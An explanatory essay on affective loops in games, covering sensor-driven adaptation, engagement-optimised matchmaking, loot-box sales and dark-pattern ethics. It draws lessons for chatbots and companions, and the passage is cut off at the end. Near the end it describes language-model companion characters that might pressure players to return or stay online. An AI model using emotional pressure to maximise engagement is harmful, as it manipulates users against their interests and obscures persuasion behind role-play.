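# When Systems Adapt to Our Emotions: Engagement and Manipulation in Games, AI Assistants and Companions

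## What is the affective loop, and what happens at the elicitation stage?

An affective loop is a cycle in which a computer system does something that brings out an emotion in a person, detects outward signs of it, infers the emotion from those signs, and changes what it does next. Researchers have studied such loops mostly in video games, where a horror game might darken a corridor when the player's pulse settles. Something similar now happens in conversational AI, where a chatbot may soften its tone when a user sounds upset. The chatbot may be an assistant, which people use for information, advice and general tasks, or a companion, which its maker offers as a friend, partner, confidant or character. Both raise the question, which game designers faced first, of when stirring people's feelings to keep them involved becomes manipulation.

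The loop belongs to affective computing, a field that took shape around the engineer Rosalind Picard's 1997 book of that name. "Affect" covers both emotions and moods, though the line between them is blurry. Emotions are fairly short responses to something in particular, such as fright at a bang, and show in the body as well as in what the person feels. Moods last longer and often have no clear object, so someone can be irritable all afternoon without being angry at anything.

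Researchers often represent feelings in a program using two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to worked up. Terror and delight are both high in arousal but far apart in valence, while sadness and contentment are both low in arousal. Arousal is much easier to detect from the body than valence. Skin conductance, a measure of how well the skin carries a small electric current, rises when a person sweats. Yannakakis and Paiva point out in *Emotion in Games* that this rise can mean frustration or excitement, so the program also needs to know whether the player has just died or just finished the level.

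### Four stages in a virtual supermarket

*Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023) splits the loop into elicitation, sensing, detection and adaptation. One of its examples is StartleMart, a game for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition that can follow extreme stress. The game borrows from exposure therapy, in which a therapist confronts patients with what frightens them in a controlled way so that their reaction weakens. It also draws on stress inoculation training, which uses stressful situations with no direct link to the original trauma. The game uses a supermarket for this because some veterans find shopping so hard that they avoid it or bring a helper, as *The Games for Health Prototype* (Holmgård, Yannakakis and Khaled) explains.

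Elicitation is the stage in which content or behaviour induces the emotion. StartleMart does this with stressors that its designers matched to common symptoms of PTSD, such as a heightened startle response and the reliving of traumatic memories. The player has a shopping list and a countdown, and hidden corners in the aisles prevent a full view of the shop. A trolley blocks the way, two shoppers break off their conversation and stare, a dog barks at the entrance, and glass shatters at random spots. Once in each mission, the shop gives way to a flashback of Afghanistan. In one, a man striding angrily down the aisle turns into a man running at the player.

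The sensing stage collects signs of the player's emotion. In StartleMart, sensors on three fingers of the player's non-dominant hand measure skin conductance and pulse. Skin conductance is a fairly clean sign of arousal because only the sympathetic nervous system, which drives the body's response to threat, controls the sweat glands. The system that calms the body also affects the heart, so Holmgård, Yannakakis and colleagues added pulse to the analysis in *Multimodal PTSD Characterization via the StartleMart Game*, hoping to see relaxation as well as stress. Other games use cameras, microphones or logs of play. Logs are easy to collect but indirect, because a player who stops moving could be planning, talking on the phone or bored.

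Detection turns the signals into a judgement about what the person feels. The evidence for this from StartleMart is weaker than its makers' summary implies. In *Stress Detection for PTSD via the StartleMart Game*, Holmgård, Yannakakis and colleagues (2013) recorded 14 Danish veterans and called their bodily responses "highly correlated" with the severity of their symptoms, but the strongest of those correlations was 0.35. All the men were taking antidepressants that tend to damp the sweat response, which may have hidden part of the effect, but the sample was also small.

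In a later analysis, *To Rank or to Classify?*, Holmgård, Yannakakis and colleagues compared reported stress with skin response for individual events. Thirteen veterans named the most stressful moment of each session, then compared the session's events two at a time, with screenshots as reminders. Most of the men tended to name the flashbacks, although on average their skin reacted more strongly to other things. On a scale from −1 (the report never matches the skin response) to 1 (it always does), the single picks scored −0.86 and the paired comparisons 0.43, which means they matched in about 7% and 71% of cases. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because random guessing would rarely pick the right event out of many but would get half of all pairs right. Still, the paired reports clearly track the skin response, unlike the single picks.

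In this analysis, Holmgård and colleagues treated the skin readings as the truth and tested the men's reports against them. In their earlier work, they had used the reports to check the skin readings. Both choices are defensible, but in a working affective loop the designer has to decide which measure to trust about the patient.

The last stage is adaptation, in which the system changes its next content in the light of the emotion it has detected. Yannakakis and Melhart describe StartleMart as a game that does this, triggering sounds and flashbacks according to the patient's skin conductance. The original papers do not bear that out. The veterans played three missions in a fixed order, from the one the designers assumed to be least stressful to the one they assumed to be most stressful, whatever the sensors showed. Adaptation was the "next step" for Holmgård and colleagues, who wanted the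 game to find the most potent stimuli for each patient from that patient's earlier responses. Nor does anyone know from these trials whether the game helps: Holmgård and colleagues wrote that this would take a randomised study. (*Nevermind*, a commercial horror game from 2015, does close the loop, altering its visuals and sounds with the player's stress.)

### Who was meant to steer

The idea predates its use in games that read their players. In *eMoto* (2005), Sundström, Ståhl and Höök presented a messaging service for mobile phones. After writing a text message, the user chose a background to express its feeling by squeezing and waving a sensor-equipped stylus to move through a huge circle of colours, shapes and animations. Hard pressure led towards negative emotions, and lively movement led towards high arousal, so the user's hand gestures corresponded to the two scales of valence and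 arousal.

In the affective loop, acting out an emotion tends to bring some of it on. The colours respond to the gesture and strengthen the feeling, so she gestures with more conviction. Sundström and colleagues tested the system with 18 women, who had to find backgrounds for messages about imagined events. While responding to one event, a night out spoiled by a racist doorman, a participant clenched her teeth and said how angry she was. Twelve of the 18 felt relaxed about using their bodies this way, and six were very uncomfortable. The researchers judged involvement partly from their own reading of the video, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

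According to the paper, though, users were to stay in control by expressing their own emotions "rather than having their emotions interpreted by the system". They could express a feeling they did not have. The designers kept the colours ambiguous so that sender and receiver could settle the meaning of the message between them.

Boehner, DePaula and colleagues (2007) gave this approach a theory in *How emotion is made and measured*. They objected to treating emotion as information inside a person that a machine can extract. They argued that people make emotions partly through dealing with one another, and that culture supplies the meanings. On the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, for instance, the word *song* means something like anger, but without the antisocial connotations that anger has in the West. If they are right, a system should help people understand their own feelings, and its designers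 should judge it by whether it prompts awareness and reflection, not by whether it guesses the "right" emotion. A racing pulse may still be evidence of what someone feels, even if culture shapes emotion, but the argument counts against any system that overrides a person's account of their own feelings because of sensor data.

Game researchers kept the name "affective loop" but changed the design. Yannakakis and Paiva credit Sundström with the loop, yet they define it as a system that can elicit, detect and respond to its user's emotions, whereas eMoto's designers had chosen not to detect them. Yannakakis and Paiva also describe designers as choosing the emotional states, and the sequences of states, that they want to put the player through. In later work by Yannakakis and Melhart, the last stage is meant to keep the player's experience "within predetermined bounds", which the player does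 not set.

This takes control away from the user. An eMoto user decides what to express with the stylus, can fake it, and picks the result herself. A player with electrodes on his fingers cannot easily control how much he sweats. A model infers his emotion from the sweat, and he may never learn which change in the game resulted.

The contrast has limits. Even eMoto's designers wanted users to be "pulled" into the loop, and a player who buys a horror game has chosen to be frightened and can switch the game off. When patients played StartleMart, a trained psychologist sat in the room, ready to step in, and several patients said that playing had shown them which parts of a supermarket troubled them most. That is close to what Boehner and colleagues were asking for, even though the game relied on sensors. So a sensor does not by itself take control away from the user. That depends largely on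 who sees the readings and what the system uses them for.

That second matter is called the target of adaptation, the quantity that designers build or train a system to raise or hold steady. It could be tension, enjoyment, well-being, spending or time. Engagement is also a possible target, but the word has more than one meaning. Yannakakis and Paiva list it among players' emotional states, beside fear and frustration. In the games and app business, it usually means how much and how long someone uses a product, which is the sense that matters for comparing games with chatbots. Engagement in this sense is different from enjoyment or benefit, because people can spend hours on something they neither like nor benefit from.

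### What does the eliciting

Yannakakis and Melhart sort the things in a game that can bring out emotion into context, agents and content.

Context covers the genre, the device, the number of players, how much of the world a player can see, how much depends on chance, and which actions are available. StartleMart is a single-player training game on a desktop computer, seen in the first person, so trouble can be hidden around a corner. Agents are the computer-controlled characters, such as the shoppers who stare, including their faces, speech and behaviour. Content is nearly everything else, from sound and lighting to story, rules and level layout, and includes StartleMart's barking dog and flashbacks.

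The sorting matters because the context rarely changes during play. A shooter does not normally become a puzzle game because its player is tense. Adaptation therefore has to work through agents and content, usually several elements at once. A frightening story, for example, works better when an expressive character tells it in a badly lit dungeon with suitable sounds. Other human players are also a powerful source of emotion, but Yannakakis and Paiva leave them off their list because a loop cannot directly control them.

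Agents are the least explored of the three means of elicitation. Yannakakis and Melhart found surprisingly little research on how computer-controlled characters stir emotion in players, despite plenty of work on making such characters believable. This gap is awkward for anyone who wants to apply lessons from games to chatbots. A text chatbot has no dungeon or lighting, so almost all of its power to move a user lies in the agent and what it writes.

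### What a film cannot do

Films and novels also elicit emotion, often more strongly than games, and few people find that sinister in itself. But their content is fixed, so it can't change in response to anyone's emotions. A director guesses how audiences in general will react, and the finished film plays the same scenes whether a viewer is bored or has just come from a funeral.

Unlike films, all games react to what the player does, but only games with an affective loop also react to what the player seems to feel. In the StartleMart trials, patients could walk where they liked, but their skin readings did not change what happened next. Holmgård and colleagues noted that a player's freedom of action reduces the therapist's control over the flow of events. An affective loop restores some of that control because the system can wait for a response and try something else if none comes.

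People have always watched each other's reactions and adjusted to them. A comedian drops a line of jokes that isn't getting laughs, and in the virtual-reality therapies that came before StartleMart, the therapist often adjusted the scene by hand during the session. Software takes over both tasks, and it can record what worked on a particular person. A system that learns which stimulus affects a patient most could be what that patient needs in exposure therapy. The same ability would work just as well in a product designed to get more of the patient's time or money.

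## How do games adapt to a player's feelings, and does it work?

StartleMart never reached adaptation, the last of the loop's four stages. Games that do reach it mostly adjust their difficulty, which designers call dynamic difficulty adjustment. *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) describes the aim as a player who is "neither bored nor overwhelmed". This aim comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of flow, the absorption people feel when a task is about as hard as they can manage.

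The simplest adaptive games count deaths, failed jumps or seconds taken, compare the count with a threshold, and make the next stretch easier or harder. This doesn't measure feelings, since the count is the same whether a player who keeps dying is fed up or having a wonderful time. Some designers therefore add a sensor. *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation* (Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca, 2025) describes a platform game by Rosa and colleagues that used deaths, missed jumps and skin conductance to adjust the size of the platforms, the gaps between them and how high the player could jump. More players finished the levels when the difficulty adapted, and the version with the sensor came closer to what players considered the right difficulty.

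### A game that punishes panic

Most difficulty adjustment helps players who struggle, but the horror game *Nevermind* becomes harder when a sensor detects arousal and returns to its easier default state when the player calms down. Reynolds (2013), who designed the game, described this in a short paper also called *Nevermind*. The player is a scientist who enters the minds of trauma patients to piece together a lost memory. A chest strap records the player's heartbeat, and the game calculates heart rate variability, which is how much the time between beats varies. Low variability can be a sign of stress.

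GamesBeat's *Flying Mollusk’s Nevermind horror game measures how scared you get* describes a flooded room where the water rises as the player gets more stressed and drops if the player calms down, perhaps by breathing deeply. Rising water is itself stressful, so both the water and the stress would keep rising unless the player calmed down. Reynolds wanted people to learn to notice and manage their own stress, and a game that got easier whenever they panicked would give them little reason to practise. According to the game's page on Steam, an online shop, people can still play the core game without a heart sensor or webcam.

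It is unclear whether the practice carries over into ordinary life. Reynolds was planning clinical trials in 2013. MIT Technology Review's *Keep calm and play on video games that track your heart rate* (2015) reported that there was still no gold standard for measuring anxiety in such games or for teaching players to conquer it. *Designing and Utilizing Biofeedback Games for Emotion Regulation* (Lobel, Gotsis and colleagues, 2016) studied 47 *Nevermind* players and discussed which bodily measures might help relate behaviour in the game to behaviour outside it. The study is useful groundwork, but it is far from showing that players handle stress better afterwards.

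The makers of *Nevermind* had also assumed that an aroused player was a frightened one, because it was a horror game, and this turned out to be wrong. In 2016, they added software that reads emotions from a webcam picture of the face, and set the game to respond to fear, but it didn't feel right. Reynolds and her team then recorded testers' heart readings and facial expressions together, and found that arousal went with anger, disgust and close attention more than with fear. Facial expressions are weak evidence of emotion too, so this doesn't settle what the testers felt. But the team then combined the facial signals so that the webcam version behaved like the heart-rate version, which means a player concentrating hard on a puzzle could presumably still make the water rise.

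### Building a racetrack to order

Reynolds's team built the rooms and used sensor readings to alter them. A more ambitious approach is to generate the level itself around a chosen emotional pattern. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (Barthet, Branco and colleagues, 2024) does this for a rally-driving game using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error guided by a score.

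The process starts with a target line showing how arousal should rise and fall during the race. A program builds a track one piece at a time from straights, bends, loops and ramps, and a computer-controlled car then drives three laps. Every three seconds of the race, a model predicts whether a player's arousal would go up or down. It bases each prediction on the most similar moments (in speed, score, distance from the other cars and so on) in records from more than 100 people who had played the game and reported how aroused they felt. Each track's score is the negative of the area between the predicted and target lines, so the highest possible score is zero, for a perfect match. The program keeps an archive of promising part-built tracks and repeatedly picks one, adds a piece and tests the result.

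When the target was steadily rising arousal for players in general, the predictions moved in the intended direction 88% of the time, compared with 72% for tracks made of random pieces. Tracks meant to calm players scored 96% for beginners but only 53% for one group of skilled drivers, barely better than a coin toss. The exciting tracks had more loops and bridges.

All these percentages measure agreement with the model, because no person drove the tracks. The records came from a single circuit, and the computer driver accelerated constantly and often hit other cars. Barthet and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet know whether human players would respond as predicted.

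In *LLM-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Affective Game Adaptation*, Moghaddam, Santilli and Alipour tested a shooter on 46 players. The game read their facial expressions and could change its difficulty, the colour of its zombies, the background sound or the prompts on screen. One adaptive version used reinforcement learning alone. In the other, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also suggested changes from a fixed menu. Players got further in both adaptive versions than in an unchanging one, and they found the version with the language model more engaging than the one without it. The difference in emotion between the two adaptive versions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

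### What the trials found

Most trials of emotion-adaptive games report some benefit. Croissant, Schofield and McCall (2023), in *Theories, methodologies, and effects of affect-adaptive games*, searched 3,930 papers and found 26 studies that compared such a game with a control. Seventeen of the 26, or 65%, reported statistically significant gains, in outcomes ranging from enjoyment to performance. One reported a significant loss, and eleven found no significant effect on at least some of what they measured.

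The trials were small, with a median of 24 participants, and none justified its sample size by calculating how many people it needed. Croissant and colleagues estimate that half the studies had a 46% chance or less of detecting a medium-sized effect. Trials that small often miss real effects and exaggerate many of those they find, because only a big difference can reach statistical significance in a small group. One study of 30 people reported a gain in engagement of more than five standard deviations, which is very hard to believe. The largest study, with 294 people, found no effect on players' experience, although it inferred their emotions from their choices in the game, using rules its designers wrote.

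Even a solid gain would not show that responding to players' feelings caused it. Of the 26 studies, 20 (77%) adapted difficulty, and 15 (58%) never tested whether the material they changed produced the intended emotion. Researchers might, for example, have made platforms smaller, assuming that smaller platforms are more challenging and that more challenge makes a bored player less bored. If players then enjoyed the game more, the reason could be that the new difficulty suited them better.

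A fairer test would compare a game that adapts to emotion with one that adapts to performance, such as how often the player dies, which can be tracked without sensors. Croissant and colleagues list four studies that did so. One, with nine participants, favoured adapting to emotion. Two found no effect, and in the fourth the emotional version did slightly worse. Stein and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 24 players of a shooter. A headset that measures brain activity triggered the changes in the game. According to Lopes and colleagues, this version beat both an unchanging game and one that adapted by simple rules, but the main measure of success was excitement, measured from brain activity, the same kind of signal that triggered the changes. On this evidence, it's hard to say that adapting to emotion works much better than adapting to performance.

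In a review revised in June 2026, Lopes and colleagues looked for studies of games with a complete loop, in which data about the player feeds a model of the player's experience and the model then changes the game. They found 23 from 672 search records, though their search terms were narrow, so this is not a complete count. Twenty studies aimed to adjust difficulty. Seven named emotion as a goal, and five of those also adjusted difficulty. Lopes and colleagues therefore separate "affect-informed" adaptation, which uses emotional information to pursue some other goal, from "affective" adaptation, where the emotion is itself the goal. The distinction is useful because a game can measure frustration without being designed to reduce it.

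The clearest example they found of emotion as the goal was *Vanish*, a horror game that Nogueira and colleagues tested on 24 people. The game estimated valence and arousal from heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity. It then altered the level layout, creature encounters, sights and sounds, and the player character's abilities. Compared with a version without sensors, the adaptive version changed players' immersion, tension, and positive and negative feelings.

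The best evidence that adaptation can improve how players feel comes from a later experiment by Croissant, Frister and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Methodological Approaches in Affect-Adaptive Video Game Design*. In a first round, 161 people played an arcade-style game and reported their feelings, so that the team could learn how changes such as faster enemy attacks affected them. Most earlier researchers had skipped this step. In a second round with 158 people, the game set the speed of attacks using a model of each player's state. Those players reported more pleasant feelings than both people whose game did not adapt and people whose game adapted only to the level they had reached. The model used how often the player blocked attacks and died, so it needed no body sensors.

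### When the target is retention

Companies have their own reasons to adjust difficulty. Sepulveda and colleagues mention that it may affect whether players come back and how much money the game makes from them. Lost players are usually measured by churn, which counts people who stop playing for a set period. *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players* (2020) used records of 95,266 players of *Angry Birds Dream Blast*, a free mobile game, and counted players as churned if they stopped for at least seven days after trying a level. Players who left without completing a level were more likely to do so at hard levels (the correlation between a level's pass rate and this kind of churn was −0.586). When all players who left were included, the correlation weakened to −0.144, so difficulty explains only some of the churn.

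Some tests on live games involve large numbers of players. *DL-DDA* (2021) used machine learning to set point targets for about 200,000 players in an eight-day feature of a Playtika game. About 800,000 others got targets from the hand-written rules already in use. Completion rates varied much less in the machine-learning group. Lopes and colleagues describe a test by Sifa and colleagues with 25,686 players of an online role-playing game, in which software recommended quests to suit each player's skills and preferences. The best version retained more players than random choice or fixed rules did.

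A median of 24 participants is tiny compared with these figures. A company that runs an online game already has players and records of what they do, and it can log whether someone comes back far more easily than it can find out how they feel. So developers have much better data for optimising retention than anyone has for emotion.

Researchers at Electronic Arts (EA), the publisher of *Madden NFL* and, at the time, *FIFA*, wanted to make retention the main goal of difficulty adjustment. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) criticises the common practice of stepping in when a player seems bored or frustrated, arguing that nobody can work out how strong the intervention should be without a number to maximise. In the same year, several of the same researchers applied similar reasoning to matchmaking, which decides who plays against whom online.

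### Choosing opponents to reduce churn

Matchmaking systems usually pair people of similar skill because designers assume that players want fair games. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed choosing the pairs that would lose the fewest players instead. (The letters stand for "engagement optimized matchmaking".) For a queue of people waiting to play one against one, the system looks for

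$$M^* = \arg\min_M \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \left[ c(s_i, s_j) + c(s_j, s_i) \right]$$

Here *M* is one way of pairing off everyone in the queue. The term *sᵢ* is the state of player *i*, which includes skill, recent results and how often they play. The first *c* is the chance that player *i* stops playing after a match with player *j*, and the second is the chance that *j* does. *M\** is the pairing with the lowest total.

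To estimate the churn risk for a pair of players, the system first uses skill ratings to predict how likely a win, loss or draw is. A second model uses each player's recent history to predict how likely they are to leave after each result. The system then averages these chances of leaving, weighted by how likely each result is. Standard algorithms can then find the best set of pairs without trying every combination.

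History matters because the same result can have different effects on different players. Chen and colleagues gave these figures from a popular EA game, where W is a win, L a loss and D a draw, apparently in order of play:

| Last three results | Players who then stopped for 7 days |
|---|---|
| DLW, LLW, LDW or DDD | 2.6–2.7% |
| WWW | 3.7% |
| DLL, LWL or LDL | 4.6–4.7% |
| WWL | 4.9% |
| LLL | 5.1% |

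Suppose Ana has just lost two matches and now plays Ben, who has just won two. If Ana wins, her risk is about 2.65% and Ben's is 4.9%, or about 7.6% together. If Ben wins, Ana's risk is 5.1% and his is 3.7%, or 8.8% together. The system can't decide who wins, so it tries to match Ana with an opponent she will probably beat. Ben is a good choice if she is the stronger player.

Suppose two more people join the queue, so that it holds two players on two losses and two on two wins, and no match ends in a draw. Pairing losers with losers and winners with winners gives a total of 16.35%. Pairing each loser with an equally skilled winner gives the same total. But if each loser has an 80% chance of beating the winner, the total falls to 15.6%. In this example, the system can improve on fair matches only with lopsided ones that favour the players who have been losing.

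Chen and colleagues thought the effect of fair matches on retention depended on the game. If churn depended only on the next result, fair matches would be best when a win and a loss together drove away more people than two draws, and worst when two draws drove away more. They argued that a company should check which is true of its own game.

However, the table doesn't show that winning keeps people playing. Players who lose three times in a row may be newer or less committed, and so more likely to quit anyway. Giving them an easy win might not stop them from quitting.

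The team also tested the system only in a simulation, not on real players. They built it from 36.9 million matches by 1.68 million people, and counted someone as churned after only eight hours without a match. With 500 people in the queue, the new system kept an average of 261.19 after a round, compared with 259.24 for matching by skill. It kept about 0.7% more players across the four larger queue sizes, but slightly fewer with 100 people in the queue. Chen and colleagues calculated that the advantage could reach 15% after 20 rounds, but this assumes that it compounds at the same rate every time, and they did not follow the same players from round to round. More seriously, they used the same churn model to choose the new system's pairs and to determine who left, so, as with the racetracks, the test could not show whether the model was wrong about people.

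The results therefore do not show that EA put the system into any game, or that it would work there, but they do show how little a company would have to change to pursue a different target. The formula includes no measure of how players feel. Frustration affects the pairing only if it predicts that a player will leave, so the system would not act to relieve frustration that kept someone playing. Chen and colleagues noted that a developer could tune the objective for other interests, such as "in-game time, or even spending". To target spending, the developer would replace the model of churn with a model of spending and keep the same pairing method. If the new model predicted that some people would buy more after a heavy defeat, the system would favour matches that they were likely to lose.

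### The lawsuit and the patents

Some players suspected that EA was already doing something like this. In November 2020, three people in California brought a proposed class action claiming that the company used difficulty adjustment in its *FIFA*, *Madden NFL* and *NHL* games to make players' teams perform worse than they should. They alleged that EA did this to sell more loot boxes, packs of virtual items whose contents the buyer discovers only after paying. EA held a patent on difficulty adjustment but said it had never used the technology in those games. The three dropped the case in early 2021. EA said they did so after it gave them technical information and let them speak to its engineers. No court ruled on the claim, though the way the case ended favours EA's account.

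Patents also show some of what companies have considered. In *Unfair play?*, King, Delfabbro and colleagues (2019) examined 13 patents for in-game sales systems and compared them with Australian consumer protections. Some of the designs would track a player's behavior and adjust offers or prices accordingly to keep the player spending, with few or no guarantees such as refunds. King and colleagues judged that some of these systems could be unfair or exploitative, particularly for adolescents and people who already have trouble controlling their play. A patent doesn't show that a company built what it describes, and players can rarely check because they can't see the software that would make the adjustments.

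## Where have game researchers drawn the line?

EA denied secretly weakening players' teams to sell them loot boxes. Most people would call that practice wrong. But designers also trick players in ways that players enjoy, and it is hard to say what makes some tricks acceptable and others wrong.

In *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (2013), Zagal, Björk and Lewis made one of the earliest and most influential attempts to draw the line. They borrowed the term "dark pattern" from a website that collected user interfaces meant to trick people, and applied it to recurring features of gameplay. They first ruled out mere bad design by counting a pattern as dark only if its designer intended it. Making people fight weak enemies over and over wastes their time, but it isn't unethical if the designer was just careless or short of money.

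### Games that hurt willing players

*Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013) first defines a dark pattern as one "used intentionally by a game creator to cause negative experiences for players". But some people want negative experiences. *PainStation* punishes its players with electric shocks, burns and lashes. *Dark Room Sex Game*, a rhythm game with sound but no pictures, is meant to embarrass its players. In *Now It's Personal*, Wilson and Sicart (2010) called such design "abusive game design" and saw it as a dialogue between player and designer. Markus Montola, a games researcher, had also described role-players who deliberately put themselves through intense distress.

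Nobody has wronged these players, because they knowingly chose what they are getting. The second draft therefore added "without those players' consent".

On this view, consent requires knowledge. Zagal and colleagues compared using a system to entering a contract. They argued that there is no real agreement if the system offers one thing and supplies another, even when the result is good for the person. One of their examples was a game that tricks people into exercising more.

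### Lying for the player's benefit

*Eternal Darkness* is a horror game whose main character is slowly going mad. Players sometimes see fake messages that the game has crashed or that a saved file is gone. They haven't agreed to this, and a warning would ruin the effect. In many racing games, the cars behind speed up when the player gets too far ahead, a trick known as rubber banding. Zagal and colleagues argued that in both cases the designers deceive players to give them a more intense or memorable experience.

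To deal with such cases, they turned to the disclosure principle, which Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed in 1999 for persuasive technology. Under this principle, creators should tell people why and how the technology tries to persuade them, and what the intended result is, unless saying so would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Frightening someone who has bought a horror game is presumably an ethical goal, and announcing the fake crash would undermine it. In the third draft, a dark pattern therefore had to go against players' best interests as well as lack their consent.

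By this test, *Eternal Darkness* is not dark, but neither is the exercise game, because it is good for its players. Yet Zagal and colleagues had just said that society would consider such a trick unethical or illegal. It is also unclear who decides what a player's best interests are. In the racing example, they infer them from the designers' aim of creating an exciting race, but a driver who has earned a long lead might prefer to keep it.

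The final definition changes one detail, requiring only that the negative experiences are "likely to happen without their consent". An experienced player may see through a trick that fools a beginner. Zagal and colleagues called this understanding "manipulation literacy", and thought that a pattern stops being dark once players understand it well enough to consent. That seems too generous because, as they noted themselves, people find it hard to act against their own biases even when they know about them. A player may know why a countdown makes her want to buy something and still buy it.

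There is some evidence that experience changes how people respond to deception. In *When AI Deceives*, Yang (2026) analysed 160,835 reviews of the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate 3*, which 96% of the reviewers liked. Greater awareness of deception was associated with slightly lower ratings, a difference of about 0.4 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels of awareness observed. Novices accounted for the drop, while veterans' ratings barely changed. But players who hated being deceived may have quit before becoming veterans. Yang also counted betrayals by characters and hidden plotlines as deception, though most people would consider these part of the story.

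Gualeni and Van de Mosselaer (2021), in *Ludic Unreliability and Deceptive Game Design*, use "deceptive game design" for a benign kind of trickery: misleading players about the designer's intentions in order to surprise, confuse or excite them, in the players' own interest. They distinguish overt deception, which players eventually discover, from covert deception, which stays hidden. Psaila (2026), in *Deceptive Design in VR Games*, gives covert examples from virtual reality. *Half-Life: Alyx* secretly alters the physics of the player's hands to make movements smoother, and *Horizon: Call of the Mountain* uses eye tracking to help players' throws hit their targets. Players probably don't mind these tricks, but if designers never reveal them, players can't say whether they do, and the designers have to judge the players' interests for them.

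### Does telling players spoil the game?

A designer who relies on the exception to the disclosure principle is making a factual claim that telling people would spoil the experience. That claim may well be wrong for difficulty adjustment.

Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*, had 120 people shoot at zombie toys against a 90-second clock. For half of them, the clock ran imperceptibly faster or slower depending on how well they were doing. In each half, some people heard nothing about this, some heard that the clock adapted, and some heard exactly how. The adaptive clock made people feel more immersed, and so did the full explanation. The explanation showed no sign of reducing the adaptation's benefit. A second experiment, with 60 people, a different game and longer sessions, gave a similar result.

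The explanation also worked on people who had an ordinary clock. Some of the benefit therefore comes from believing that a game adapts, and a developer could get that part by falsely claiming that it does. The experiments also tested an easy case, because the adaptive clock gave weaker players extra time and nobody was selling anything. Players would presumably react less well to learning that a level became harder whenever they seemed likely to pay to skip it.

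### What emotional selling looks like

Emotion plays only a small part in the 2013 paper, where most of the patterns make players lose time, money or friends. *FarmVille* players, for example, had to come back on schedule or their crops withered. In one borderline case, *SimCity Social* offered players a discount and stressed that they would never see it again. Zagal and colleagues asked when using psychology stops being good design and becomes exploitation, but left the question open.

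In *The Ethics of AI in Games*, Melhart, Togelius and colleagues (2023) start from emotion instead. Two of them, Holmgård and Yannakakis, had worked on StartleMart. The group examines the affective loop one stage at a time. At the elicitation stage, they see people's ownership of their own emotions and autonomy over them as the main issue.

Their examples are mostly sales methods. They write that loot boxes use the same psychological triggers as gambling. With a battle pass, the player pays for access to a set of rewards but then has to unlock them by playing before a deadline. Melhart and colleagues attribute its pull to social pressure and the fear of missing out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *First Contact with Dark Patterns and Deceptive Designs* that someone who pays but doesn't play enough can end up with nothing. Players therefore have a reason to continue even after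 they stop enjoying the game, because quitting would waste their money.

Neither design requires a company to detect anyone's emotions, since it can sell the same pass to everybody. The loop would help a company choose whom to target and when. Companies already use models to predict which players will leave, and similar models can pick out the heaviest spenders, whom the industry calls "whales". A model that also estimated mood could time an advertisement or offer for the moment when a player was most likely to give in. Melhart and colleagues say the technology makes this possible, but they do not claim to have found a company doing it.

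They also point out that the same models could protect people. The signs of addiction include mood modification (using an activity to change how one feels) and tolerance (a fading response to the same stimulus). A model of emotion might detect both and flag players at risk. The idea is reasonable, but the signs are ambiguous, because many people play to cheer themselves up and a fading response may just be boredom. The company would also have to act on warnings about players who might be among its most profitable customers.

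### Inside and outside the magic circle

Melhart and colleagues do not want designers to disclose every adaptation, because uncertainty is part of the fun. They cite research in which players who were succeeding enjoyed a game more when its outcome was less certain. They think hidden adaptation can be acceptable as long as the model does not reach beyond the "magic circle", the agreed boundary of play inside which events do not carry their ordinary meaning and consequences. For example, a poker player who bluffs has not lied to her friends in the usual sense.

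When a company uses detected emotion to inform how it makes money from players, the effects reach outside the circle. Melhart and colleagues hold that the company should then tell players, clearly and fully, what the model produces and what it is for. Suppose a horror game measures a player's pulse and moves a monster closer in response. Under their rule, the designers don't have to tell the player. If the game uses the same pulse data to offer him a discounted weapon when his panic peaks, the company should tell him.

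Players seem broadly comfortable with adaptation that stays inside the game. In *It depends on where AI is used*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 310 people aged 17 to 34, recruited through Chinese social media. When asked about AI that adjusts a game's balance, 34.5% mentioned less frustration as a benefit. Only 6.5% objected that it impaired their autonomy, and 1.7% that it lessened their sense of achievement. However, the question didn't specify that the adjustment would be secret or based on emotion, and more people might have objected to either.

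The rule also deals with money better than with time. The matchmaking framework from EA's researchers would change only who plays whom, which is well inside the game, but it is designed to stop players leaving. Losing a night's sleep is as real a loss as losing £10. A stricter rule would make companies disclose any target outside the game, whether or not money was involved.

Characters that run on language models make the boundary harder to see. *AI Native Games* (2026), a survey of games built around generative AI, raises the possibility of a companion character who pressures the player to return. If an innkeeper begs the player to stay a little longer, that could be good storytelling, a way to keep them online, or both. The survey accepts that personalisation can be good, and identifies the problem as opacity and how much more the company knows than the player. It recommends letting players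 reset what characters remember and making it possible to tell role-play from persuasion.

### Is it all a matter of taste?

Deterding, Stenros and Montola (2020), in *Against "Dark Game Design Patterns"*, think dark patterns are a poor place to start. (This is the same Montola whose distressed role-players had helped to sink the first draft.)

Zagal and colleagues are inconsistent about what makes a game design pattern dark. By definition, it depends on what the designer intended and what the player agreed to, and neither can be found by inspecting a game's rules, such as one that makes crops wither. Yet they called particular features dark in a series of games, while repeating that darkness depends on context. They could have avoided this by asking players and developers what they found objectionable, but they appealed to what most players would think, without any data.

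This criticism is right about the catalogue. Zagal and colleagues consider it dark for a game to require players to turn up at set times, as *FarmVille* does. But they are much less concerned about a rare black lion in *World of Warcraft* that appears on a timer, because players can happily ignore it. The feature is much the same in both games, so something else must explain why they judge the two differently.

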